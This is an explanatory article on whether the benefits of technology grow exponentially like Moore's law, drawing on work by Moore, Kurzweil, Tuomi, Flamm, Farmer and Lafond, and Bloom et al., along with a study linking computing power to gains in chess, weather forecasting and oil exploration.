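# Does technological progress measured by benefit follow an exponential trend like Moore's law?

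## What it means to say that technology grows exponentially

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People also use the term loosely for the falling cost of computing in general. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and several writers, most prominently the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, have argued that technology as a whole grows this way. Most people value components for the benefits they help provide, such as clearer photographs, earlier diagnoses, or longer lives. Whether those benefits also grow exponentially depends on how much people gain from better chips, and a thousandfold improvement in a chip can produce a much smaller improvement for the person.

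### Moore's observation

Moore made his forecast in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), an article for the trade magazine Electronics, while he was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor. His claim was narrower than the popular version, and concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to be defective, and beyond some point the cost of the rejects exceeds the savings. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it was doubling every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and arrived at 65,000 components by 1975. He drew his trend line through five data points, as the Computer History Museum notes in *1965*.

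Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the increase into its causes. Annual doubling implied that complexity should have grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but thought cleverness could contribute only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* still gives this version, adding that costs rise only minimally. The exponential trend had combined three separate trends, and its rate changed when one of them was nearly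 exhausted.

The 1965 article also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable telephones. Moore estimated how fast the number of components would grow and what they would cost, but he didn't quantify how useful any of these products would be.

### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the amount added keeps rising. If a quantity starts at $y_0$ and has a doubling time of $T$ years, its size after $t$ years is

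$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent a year, and after twenty years, or ten doublings, it is 1,024 times its starting value.

Relative growth (the percentage) and absolute growth (the amount) are easy to confuse. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the example of the early internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The relative growth was a factor of four both times, but the absolute growth was 60,000 nodes in the first period and 60 million in the second, and only the later increase made the news.

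This is why people who study exponential trends plot them on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis each tick adds a fixed amount: 0, 5, 10, 15. On a logarithmic axis each tick multiplies by a fixed factor: 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Taking the logarithm of the formula above gives

$$\log y(t) = \log y_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\, t,$$

which is the equation of a straight line in $t$. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line bends upward, the percentage growth rate is itself rising.

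A true exponential also has no moment of take-off. Every stretch looks like every other stretch once the vertical scale changes, and the apparent "knee" on an ordinary chart moves with the choice of axis. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but his own logarithmic chart shows no such part. Computing may well have passed a level at which it became useful for things people care about, but that level depends on people's needs and uses, which the curve for computing power does not show.

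S-shaped growth begins like an exponential and ends at a ceiling. The standard formula, the logistic equation, multiplies ordinary exponential growth by the share of the room still left:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the initial growth rate and $K$ is the ceiling. While $y$ is far below $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Absolute growth peaks when $y$ reaches half of $K$, and then the curve flattens. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, uses American railways as a cautionary example. Someone who extended the nineteenth-century trend in 1890 would have expected hundreds of millions of kilometres of track a century later. The country ended up with fewer than 400,000 because people moved to roads and aeroplanes.

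### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology has a limit. According to his law of accelerating returns, which he set out in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and more fully in the 2001 essay, each method of doing something, which he calls a paradigm, follows its own S-curve. As a paradigm nears its limit, the pressure to replace it grows and a new one takes over. Together, the successive S-curves form one continuing exponential.

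Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the price-performance of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, meaning how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the line on his chart bends upward even on a logarithmic axis.

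The mechanism is feedback: better tools help people to build still better tools. In Kurzweil's simple model, the power of computing per unit of cost, $V$, is proportional to the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, $W$, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V.$$

Together these give $dW/dt = C_1 C_2 W$, whose solution is an exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, producing what Kurzweil calls a double exponential.

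The feedback loop produces exponential growth only if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the knowledge already there. Kurzweil thinks this assumption is conservative, since independent inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. But if discoveries get harder to make, so that the rate is proportional only to the square root of existing knowledge, the same loop produces growth with the square of time, which is fast at first but much slower than exponential in the long run. The chain of S-curves adds up to a steady exponential only if new paradigms arrive at regular intervals, each with a ceiling higher than the last by a constant *factor*. If each ceiling is higher only by a constant amount, the sum is a straight line.

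Kurzweil has not always given the law the same scope. The 2001 essay says that it "applies to all of technology". In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, he limited the exponential to the processing and movement of information. He conceded that transport had levelled off at the top of an S-curve, arguing that communication now met many of the needs that transport had served. The 2024 book defines the law as a statement about information technologies getting exponentially cheaper. It estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, which works out to a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Yet the same book credits the law with "exponential improvements" across a very wide range of measures of human wellbeing, and one of its chapters is titled "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better". The claim that cheaper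 computing leads to better lives needs its own evidence, because the feedback model has no variable for benefit.

### From components to benefit

Several links lie between a chip and a better life, and a phone camera has all of them.

Technological growth can be measured in components, such as the pixels on a camera's chip. In 1991 Kodak's DCS 100, one of the early digital cameras, had 1.3 million pixels on a chip the size of a thumbnail. It cost up to 25,000 dollars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*. Another measure is price-performance, which here means the number of pixels that a dollar buys. The teaching site MathBench puts it at about 140 in 1994 and 20,000 in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is a 143-fold rise in eleven years, or a doubling about every eighteen months, slightly faster than Moore's law.

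Another kind of measure is performance, or how well a device does its job. For a camera, this means how good the pictures are, which can be measured by print size or by the amount of visual noise in a photograph taken at dusk. The DCS 100 had enough pixels for a sharp print of 5 by 7 inches. A print twice as wide and twice as tall needs four times as many pixels.

Beyond performance, benefit measures record what people gain. One is money value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, ran a laboratory lottery in the Netherlands to find the smallest payment for which people would give up their phone cameras. The median was 68.13 euros a month, as UNSW BusinessThink reports in *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, while the camera cost 20 to 35 dollars to make. That is a large benefit from a cheap part (economists call the gap between what buyers would pay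 and what they do pay consumer surplus). But the figure is a single measurement of the value of having a camera at all. It does not measure what the last doubling of pixels was worth, and only repeated experiments over many years could show a growth rate. The final benefit measure is wellbeing, meaning whether people with better cameras live longer or are more satisfied with their lives.

Cameras show one way that a technical measure can stop tracking benefit. Kelly describes how pixel counts rose exponentially for about a decade, until buyers "shrugged off" further increases because the resolution they had was good enough. Buyers then began to care about speed and low light, which are different measures, though one can still read the change in Kurzweil's favour, as a new S-curve taking over from an old one. However, one can always find an exponential somewhere by switching to whichever measure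 is currently rising, and nobody has shown that a doubling of low-light sensitivity is worth as much to a buyer as an early doubling of resolution was.

### What happens to an output when its input doubles

How growth passes from one link to the next depends on how output relates to input. In the simplest case, output is proportional to input. For example, a school that spends the same amount on image sensors every year can buy twice as many sensors of a given resolution when pixels per dollar double.

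In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor also multiplies the output by a fixed factor, but the two factors can differ. Print width follows a power law with exponent 0.5, which is a square root. With logarithmic returns, multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. Photographers measure light this way, in "stops", where each doubling of the light reaching a sensor adds one stop. This unit suits the eye, whose response to brightness is roughly logarithmic.

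The table follows an input that doubles every two years for twenty years.

| Year | Input | Proportional output | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | starting level |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | +1 step |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | +2 steps |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | +5 steps |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | +10 steps |
| Doubling time | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | none: growth is linear |

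Under the power law, the output still grows exponentially, but more slowly. If the input doubles every $T$ years, an exponent of $\alpha$ makes the output double every $T/\alpha$ years. With 1,024 times the pixels of the DCS 100, the 5-by-7-inch print becomes about 13 by 19 feet, a size most households have no use for. With logarithmic returns, exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in the output. The output gains as much in the last two years as in the first two, even though the last doubling of the input took 512 times as much additional input as the first.

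Exponents multiply along the chain, so two successive power-law links with exponent 0.5 give an overall exponent of 0.25 and stretch a two-year doubling time to eight years. A single logarithmic link turns exponential growth into linear growth. A later power-law link cannot restore the exponential, because a straight line raised to a fixed power never grows by a constant percentage. A chart of transistor counts therefore cannot establish whether anything further along the chain grows exponentially.

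### The question in strict form

Someone who claims that the benefits of technology grow exponentially, as in Moore's law, has to specify a measure of benefit, a period and a growth rate.

Whether growth is exponential depends on the units used to measure it. If the light reaching a camera sensor doubles ten times at regular intervals, the amount of light grows exponentially, to 1,024 times its starting level, but exposure measured in stops grows linearly, because each doubling adds one stop. A measure of benefit therefore needs units that mean something apart from the curve, such as euros or years of life. Some scales rule out sustained exponential growth because they have a maximum. For example, a person who rates their life at 5 out of 10 can double that rating only once.

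The period matters because slow exponentials look like straight lines for a long time. After twenty years, something that grows by 2 percent a year is up 49 percent, while something that adds 2 percent of its starting value each year is up 40 percent. Ordinary measurement error would make the two hard to tell apart. After a century, the first has grown about sevenfold and the second threefold. It is just as hard to distinguish an exponential from the early part of an S-curve using a short record.

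Exponential growth can be slow or fast, depending on its rate. An income that rises by 2 percent a year grows exponentially, and it doubles in 35 years. At the pace of Moore's law, it would double more than seventeen times in those 35 years and end up about 185,000 times as large.

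## How well Moore's law describes chips and other technologies

Chips are the best example of steady exponential growth, but even their growth rate depends on what one counts and over which years. Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at the European Commission, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the popular versions of the law had never been valid. Kurzweil, who used "exponential" in a different sense from Tuomi, replied that the progress was plain to see.

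### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

Tuomi started with Intel's transistor counts. The company's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. On average, the count doubled in just over two years, close to Moore's 1975 forecast. If it had doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors.

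Growth between those dates was uneven. The transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 family, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Then it rose sharply, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A version released a couple of months later had 19 million, and the additional transistors were for memory.

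It is also unclear which year to assign to a chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. Moore's original claim was about chips with the lowest cost per component, which arguably makes the later date the right one. Most charts of Moore's law don't say which date they use, and someone who can choose the date for each chip can make the points form a fairly straight line.

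Other versions of the law concern the price of computing. Economists have to adjust this for quality, since a computer of 1999 did far more than one of 1989 at the same price. Tuomi cites estimates by Berndt and colleagues that adjusted desktop prices fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. At those rates, prices halved in about 42, 20 and 16 months, so on this index the late 1990s slightly beat the 18 months of the popular version of the law. Tuomi instead gives halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, because he used the formula for a price rise, and concludes that the price of computing did not halve every 18 months. His broader complaint about measurement still holds, though, because a different method, by the economist Ariel Pakes, put the fall from 1995 to 2000 at only 17 percent a year.

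*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, describes how Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. One he had bought recently ran a billion instructions per second and cost 2,000 dollars. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were correct, he would have to conclude that these machines had never existed. Their speeds and prices do imply that price-performance rose several million-fold, or doubled about every year and a half.

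However, Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Tuomi had not denied the gain or claimed that growth was linear. An exponential curve can fit any two rising points, so comparing two computers gives an average growth rate but doesn't show whether the rate was constant between them.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether doubling times stayed constant over much longer records. Their six measures were storage, bandwidth, calculating speed and the cost of each, and five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six, and in each the doubling time had shrunk. This supports Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerated over the long run, but not his double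 exponential in particular. A curve made of two ordinary exponentials with a break between them fitted about as well. So did a hyperbola, which must eventually fail because it reaches infinity at a finite date. The data came from a collection published in 2006, too early to show much of what happened next.

### The slowdown after 2004

The MIRI survey by Muehlhauser and Rieber found that some information technologies had kept improving exponentially while others had slowed. Muehlhauser wrote it because he kept meeting people who had read Kurzweil and similar authors and believed that all information technologies improve exponentially all the time. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although transistor counts kept rising. Computations per dollar were still on their exponential trend at the time of the survey. Main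 memory per dollar grew almost perfectly exponentially for many years and then slowed. Makers had once quadrupled the capacity of a memory chip every three years, but between 2006 and 2010 they only doubled it. Hard disks got cheaper at a steady rate for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices jumped and then stayed fairly flat.

The economist Kenneth Flamm explains the slowdown in processors in more detail. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost of a transistor into two factors:

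$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}.$$

For decades the cost of a given area of silicon rose only slightly, because larger wafers offset more expensive processing. The area of a transistor halved with each new generation of manufacturing equipment, because each generation made the smallest printable feature about 30 percent narrower (0.7 times 0.7 is roughly 0.5). A new generation every three years makes a transistor 21 percent cheaper each year. From the mid-1990s the industry introduced one every two years, which increased the annual drop to 29 percent.

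Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so buyers got extra speed at no extra cost. This ended around 2004, when faster chips began to give off more heat than affordable cooling could remove. Manufacturers instead used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide into parallel parts, so the remaining work limits how much faster a program can run.

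Growth in processor performance slowed sharply. Flamm measured how fast Intel's desktop processors ran a standard set of test programs. On the tests that use whole-number arithmetic, speed rose by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time rose from a year and a half to more than four years.

Price declines slowed even more. The official US price index for microprocessors, which partly adjusts for quality, fell by about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s, 11 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, and 3 percent a year between 2011 and 2015. At 3 percent a year, prices take about 23 years to halve. Memory prices fell by about 46 percent a year in the late 1990s. For 2011 to 2016, different indexes range from a fall of 14 percent a year to a small rise.

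There is some evidence against a slowdown. Intel's published figures show its cost per transistor falling by 14 to 22 percent a year up to 2014, while companies that bought chips from contract manufacturers were complaining that their costs per transistor had risen. Another study found that quality-adjusted prices of Intel processors kept falling as fast as ever. Flamm thinks this is most likely because the statistical model left out relevant chip characteristics. The slowdown shown by the speed tests is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on any price index.

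Kurzweil estimates that computing power per dollar has doubled every sixteen months since 2005. His rate differs from Flamm's mostly because they looked at different kinds of chips. The later entries on Kurzweil's chart are graphics processors and specialised AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, while Flamm tested general-purpose desktop processors. Someone training a neural network gets Kurzweil's rate of improvement, but someone running a program that can't be split into parallel parts gets something closer to Flamm's.

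Tuomi's question about counting also applies to recent chips. According to Nvidia, its H100 AI processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, Blackwell (2024) has 208 billion and Rubin (2026) has 336 billion. The count has doubled about every two years, as Moore forecast. But Blackwell and Rubin each join two pieces of silicon, while the H100 is a single piece. The count per piece rose from 80 billion to 168 billion in four years, about half the pace Moore forecast. Transistor density is also growing more slowly than it used to. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and advertises a density about 15 percent higher than the previous generation's. A new generation once doubled density.

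### How fast other technologies improve

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil thinks that Moore's law has spoiled people's expectations of everything else. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, he works out annual rates for some of the technologies that modern life depends on:

- American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950.
- The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century.
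- Indoor lighting gave 2.6 percent more light per watt each year from 1881 to 2014.
- The fuel efficiency of new American cars improved by 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 2014.
- The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010.

Most of his rates lie between 1.5 and 3 percent, roughly a tenth of the pace of chips.

Smil's figures have the same weakness as Kurzweil's comparison of two computers, since each is an average growth rate between a first and a last year. Such an average can hide changes in the rate, as Smil's own example of travel shows. The speed of crossing an ocean rose by 5.6 percent a year from 1900, when people went by liner at 35 kilometres per hour, to 1958, when the Boeing 707 flew at 885. It has hardly changed since. An average from 1900 to 2015 would make this look like steady growth of 2.8 percent a year.

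Studies that use data for every year can do better. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected inflation-adjusted yearly costs for 66 technologies. The fall in cost was statistically significant for 53 of them. The other 13 include crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The cost of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. The table gives average rates of decline for some of the 53, over periods that vary by technology.

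| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | 14 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

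Five of the 53 technologies in the data halve in cost within two years, and the other 48 take about six years or longer. The gap falls between laser diodes, the slowest of the five, and polyester fibre, the fastest of the rest.

A constant average rate doesn't mean that costs keep to a schedule. Farmer and Lafond model the cost $p$ of a technology in year $t$ as a random walk with drift:

$$\log p_t = \log p_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

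Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and $n_t$ is a random shock. In a simple trend-line model, costs return to the line after a bad year, but in a random walk each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate and long forecasts become very uncertain. They tested the model by forecasting from past dates, using only the few years of data before each date. The errors grew with time much as the model implies, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. The fastest-improving technologies also had the largest shocks. These costs are therefore exponential in a sense between Tuomi's and Kurzweil's, because the percentage change has a stable average but costs don't return to a fixed trend line.

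The sample probably makes progress look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond took whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that succeed. More than half of the 66 series are industrial chemicals, many of them from a single 1972 book. However, cost per unit can understate progress because it misses improvements in the product itself, such as later television sets being better than earlier ones.

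### Wright's law

Moore's law makes cost depend only on time, not on how many transistors have been made. Under an older rule, now called Wright's law, cost depends on experience, and each doubling of *cumulative* production (the total number of units ever made) cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. The rule grew out of a 1936 study of aeroplane costs by the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. He considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, but others have since applied the rule much more widely. The Ford Model T followed it quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

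In symbols, if $x$ is cumulative production and $c$ is the cost of a unit,

$$c = a\,x^{-w}.$$

This is a power law with a negative exponent. If $w$ is 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production makes a unit 20 percent cheaper.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what happened, as Farmer and Lafond did in their later study. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came very close. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors directly and finds that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

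The similarity has a simple explanation, which the technology scholar Devendra Sahal had proposed decades earlier. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, so that $x = x_0 e^{gt}$. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

$$c = a\,x_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt},$$

which is Moore's law with a rate of decline of $wg$. When Nagy and colleagues looked at their production data, they found roughly exponential growth in almost every case, and the rates of decline matched Sahal's formula closely.

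Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose a product gets 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If that total doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. If it doubles every ten years, the cost falls by about 2 percent a year. If the factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the cost falls more and more slowly instead of at the constant rate Moore's law predicts.

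Extrapolation therefore depends a good deal on which law is right, but the existing data can't settle that, because production of these technologies rarely stayed flat or fell for long. Causation probably runs both ways, since people learn to make units more cheaply as they make more of them, and cheaper units sell in larger numbers. But if Wright's law is even partly right, chips improved exponentially partly because their market grew exponentially, and that growth can't continue forever.

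### The research effort behind a steady trend

The number of people working on chips has grown as well. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the pace of Moore's law with the research needed to sustain it. They define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{percentage growth per year}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

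"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing firms' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. For chips, it treats growth in the number of transistors on a chip as constant at about 35 percent a year, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. The effective number of researchers grew about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by the same factor, or nearly 7 percent a year.

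They found similar declines in other fields. Corn yields grew at roughly the same percentage rate from 1969 to 2009, while research on corn seed grew more than twentyfold on a narrow definition and several-fold on a broader one. In medicine, they compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the decline was not continuous. Drug discovery also shows a long decline.

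Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The main objection is that they measure productivity by percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a processor meant adding about 2,000 in 1971 and billions by 2014. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than a hundred-thousandfold over the same period. Both measures are valid. A buyer who wants more transistors may prefer the absolute count, but percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether an exponential can sustain itself. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that chip companies also do research on speed, power use and new product designs, so their total spending overstates the effort that went into density.

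Even allowing for that, the finding weakens the feedback model behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In that model, better computers are enough to keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate, whereas the chip industry's roughly constant rate came from better computers combined with a rapidly growing research workforce.

### Why chips are an outlier

Falling costs are common across technologies, and an exponential with a wandering path describes many of them reasonably well. Chips stand out because their costs have fallen faster than most. Costs have also fallen quickly for hard disks, memory chips, laser diodes and DNA sequencers, which all store, transmit or read information. This suggests that information technologies improve faster because their parts can be shrunk. A transistor in a processor only has to be on or off, and for decades smaller transistors did this just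 as well as larger ones, while costing less and running faster. Most other technologies have to move or transform something that engineers can't shrink. An airliner has to lift passengers who weigh as much as they did in 1958, and a power station can't convert more than 100% of its heat into electricity.

The chip industry also had unusual help from its own products. Cheaper computers made it cheaper to simulate and design the next generation of chips, as Flamm notes, so Kurzweil's feedback loop was at least partly real here. Starting in the 1990s, American chipmakers, and later the global industry, drew up shared timetables so that the lenses, materials and design software for each generation would be ready together. Mollick (2006) describes the common view of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which predictions become production targets, though he thinks the law's record fits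 this reputation poorly. Tuomi stresses demand. General-purpose microprocessors let Intel make one design in enormous numbers and leave software companies to find uses for it.

Diminishing returns were much milder in chips than in farming. The eighteen-fold increase in research effort was about four doublings, and over the same 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. In corn, doubling the yield took about four doublings of effort, on the narrow definition of research.

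## What more computing power buys in chess, weather forecasting and other tasks

NOAA, the American weather agency, used nearly a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared computing power with performance in five tasks: playing chess and Go, forecasting the weather, predicting the shapes of proteins and finding oil. They concluded that performance grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially. This is true of the scores they used, but the chess score is itself logarithmic. The philosopher David Thorstad later used their result in an argument about machine intelligence.

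### The study of five tasks

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function. Thompson and colleagues use one with a separate term for computing:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}\,IT^{\gamma}.$$

Here $Y$ is output (how well a system does its task), $L$ is labour, $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings, $IT$ is computing power, and $A$ covers everything else, including better methods. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before. Exponential growth in computing power can make up for these diminishing returns. Labour and ordinary capital changed very little by comparison (NOAA's staff shrank from almost 13,000 to 11,000 between 1997 and 2015), so the study looks only at computing power.

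That production function is a power law. For their main results, though, Thompson and colleagues fitted logarithmic returns:

$$\text{performance} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{computing power}).$$

The number $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Task | Performance measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
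| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Proteins | Similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. Until 2006 the ratings come from games against people, and after that from games between programs. The estimate of 242 points is close to the 200 points that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, assumed when they planned their hardware. The Go data start in 1990. Weather forecasts four to seven days ahead improved by about as much as three-day forecasts did, though computing power explains less of the variation at longer range (73 percent at seven days).

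The protein and oil results are much less certain. Protein researchers test their programs in a regular competition called CASP, where they predict structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers from these competitions but could work out the computing power for only five systems.

Oil companies use supercomputers to turn the echoes of shock waves into maps of the rock below. The study was meant to cover four companies but ended up with only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100 percent. For BP, the regression estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised the drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, while drilling got harder by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. These estimates are hard to take literally. BP's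 computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have added 228 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100, while 21 years of harder drilling would have taken away 294. Because BP's computing power rose so steadily, the regression can hardly separate its effect from the effect of time passing, and it produces two huge estimates that mostly cancel out. More computing very probably did help BP find oil, but the 43-point estimate is too unreliable to extrapolate from.

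### Why each step takes more computing than the last

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, and judges the positions it reaches. Chess programmers call a single move by one player a ply. If a player always had 10 moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead would mean judging a million. With $b$ moves to choose from and a depth of $d$ plies, the number of positions is

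$$N = b^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}.$$

A chess program's search depth grows with the logarithm of its computing power. If there are 10 possible moves per turn, searching one ply (one player's move) deeper takes ten times as much computing power at any depth. If each ply adds about the same number of rating points, the rating also grows logarithmically with computing power.

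Good programs do better than this by discarding unpromising moves early, which makes $b$ smaller, but deciding which moves to discard also takes some computing power. The tree is far wider in Go than in chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. By the study's rough estimate, the program AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as Deep Blue had needed to beat Kasparov.

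Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how the air in each box affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions makes eight times as many. Resolution therefore follows a power law, growing with the cube root of computing power, so a tenfold increase in computing power makes each box slightly less than half as wide. The European weather centre, ECMWF, reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters also run the same forecast 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in the starting data can grow into large ones. Smaller boxes don't correct those starting errors, so the measurement of today's weather can become the main limit on forecasts.

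### Whether computing power caused the gains

"Variation explained" in the table measures only how well a line fits the data. Any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will correlate strongly. NOAA's computing power grew exponentially at such a steady rate that the calendar year would predict its forecast errors nearly as accurately as computing power does.

Thompson and colleagues admit this, and base their case for causation on tests that engineers run before buying a machine. If a forecast has to be ready within an hour, NOAA can let its model run for two, check whether the forecast improves, and then ask for a computer fast enough to do the same work in one. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that forecasts got noticeably better when NOAA installed a large new machine all at once. The researchers also argue in the study that organisations wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions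 of dollars on computers that made no difference.

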